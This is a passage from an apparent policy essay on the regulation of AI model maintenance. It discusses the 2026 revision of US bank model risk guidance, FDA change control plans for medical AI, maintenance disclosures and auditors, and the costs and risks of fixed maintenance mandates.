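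A bank that ignored the guidance, which was not law, mainly risked criticism from its supervisors, but this seems to have been enough to change behaviour. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks relied heavily on the guidance, spent a lot on repeated validation and documentation, and applied it more rigidly than the regulators had intended. Orrick advises companies that must comply with such rules, so its account may be biased, and heavy spending doesn't prove that the models became more accurate. Still, of the three sets of rules, this one provides the best evidence that official pressure leads firms to do more maintenance.

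The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* no longer includes the annual minimum and lets the frequency of monitoring depend on the model, its importance and the available data. It also says that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), from the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, says more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will not. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

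The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. It therefore covers a large bank's conventional fraud detector but not an agent that pays the bank's suppliers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

Even strict bank guidance protects the public only indirectly, because it defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. If a lending model drifts and starts refusing reliable borrowers from one part of a city, the bank loses some interest, but a family that can't buy a house may lose far more. Other laws may protect the family, but a bank that checks its model only for financial risk might decide the problem is too small to fix.

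The change gives researchers a chance to measure what the old rule achieved. If banks now review stable models every two years and their forecasts stay accurate, many of the annual reviews were probably unnecessary. If errors grow and banks respond slowly, the rule was probably preventing some skimping.

### Updating medical AI in the United States

Regulation can also make maintenance more expensive. Suppose each update to a medical AI device costs $40,000, plus $120,000 for an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If a is $5,000, a developer that bears all the losses will update every eight months, instead of every four without the application.

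The FDA's predetermined change control plans can remove much of this extra cost. A developer describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Conteh and colleagues describe this as a shift towards continuous assessment of performance. But the plan doesn't require the developer to update the model. Significant changes outside the plan may need a new authorisation, and the FDA can act against a device sold without one, but a developer faces no comparable threat for never making a permitted update.

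By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,451 medical devices that use AI. Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found discrepancies between AI tools' performance at approval and in real use, and too little continuous monitoring. These findings concern oversight in general, so they don't show whether developers with change control plans update sooner. Many AI products in hospitals don't need FDA approval, including much of the finance and personnel software that worried McCaney.

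### Making neglect visible

Better information can have the same effect as raising s, the share of losses a firm bears. If the power company notices only half of its own losses, it will choose the same maintenance interval as a company that bears only half of them. A monthly count of missed faults could correct this without any change in the law.

Customers also need information, and a short maintenance record for each model could provide it. The record might give the dates of the last drift audit and safety test, the latest ratio of observed to predicted cases, and any changes since then. Buyers could use these records to compare vendors. Conteh and colleagues describe a federal rule, HTI-1, that already requires disclosures about predictive tools in health records.

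The EU will also require reports of serious incidents under Article 73 of its AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) presents this duty as a way to detect risks early and ensure accountability. But like incident databases, these reports will probably cover mostly sudden failures.

Outside auditors can also look for gradual decline, but an auditor who depends on the vendor for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A group of hospitals could choose the auditor instead and share the cost. It would help if the auditor chose the test cases, since a vendor that knows them in advance can improve its results on those cases alone. Public inspectors may do part of this work for some systems in Europe. According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office will supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will be able to inspect them remotely or on site.

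### The case against mandates

Legal duties to maintain AI can produce paperwork without making anyone safer, because a company can write an excellent monitoring plan and then ignore its own alarms. At a discussion in Los Angeles, a moderator asked hospital executives and other participants about the AI tools their organisations had approved. Most had an approved tool, but almost all preferred a different one privately and would be tempted to use it at work if they could get away with it. If hospital staff do this, the hospital could pass every audit of the approved tool while depending on one it has never tested.

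Fixed schedules also waste money on stable models. If the monthly loss from a model grows by $100 each month, and a full round of maintenance costs $40,000, the best interval is about 28 months. A rule that required a full round every year would raise the total cost by about 39 per cent. The IHI, a healthcare improvement organisation, recommends matching the effort to the risk, with much closer monitoring for a model that influences the treatment of acutely ill patients than for one that schedules appointments. Matching effort to risk is better than using one schedule for every model, but it gives firms a reason to describe their models as low-risk.

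Duties with a fixed cost are hardest on small firms, so regulators often go easier on them. Before the 2026 revision, the OCC had told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year. The EU's amendments extend simpler paperwork and tailored limits on fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Lighter duties make sense for a local lender whose model affects few people, but they are riskier for an AI vendor, because a firm with 20 employees can sell a model to 200 hospitals. It would be better to base them on how many people a model affects than on its developer's headcount.

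Compulsory maintenance can also do direct harm. If a law had forced the owner of the suicide-attempt score to correct it after two years, the correction would have made its later predictions worse. A law can reduce this danger by requiring firms to check a model on schedule while leaving them free to decide whether to change it. The 2011 bank guidance added a useful precaution by telling banks to run the old and adjusted versions side by side, and to expect further changes if the new one did no better.
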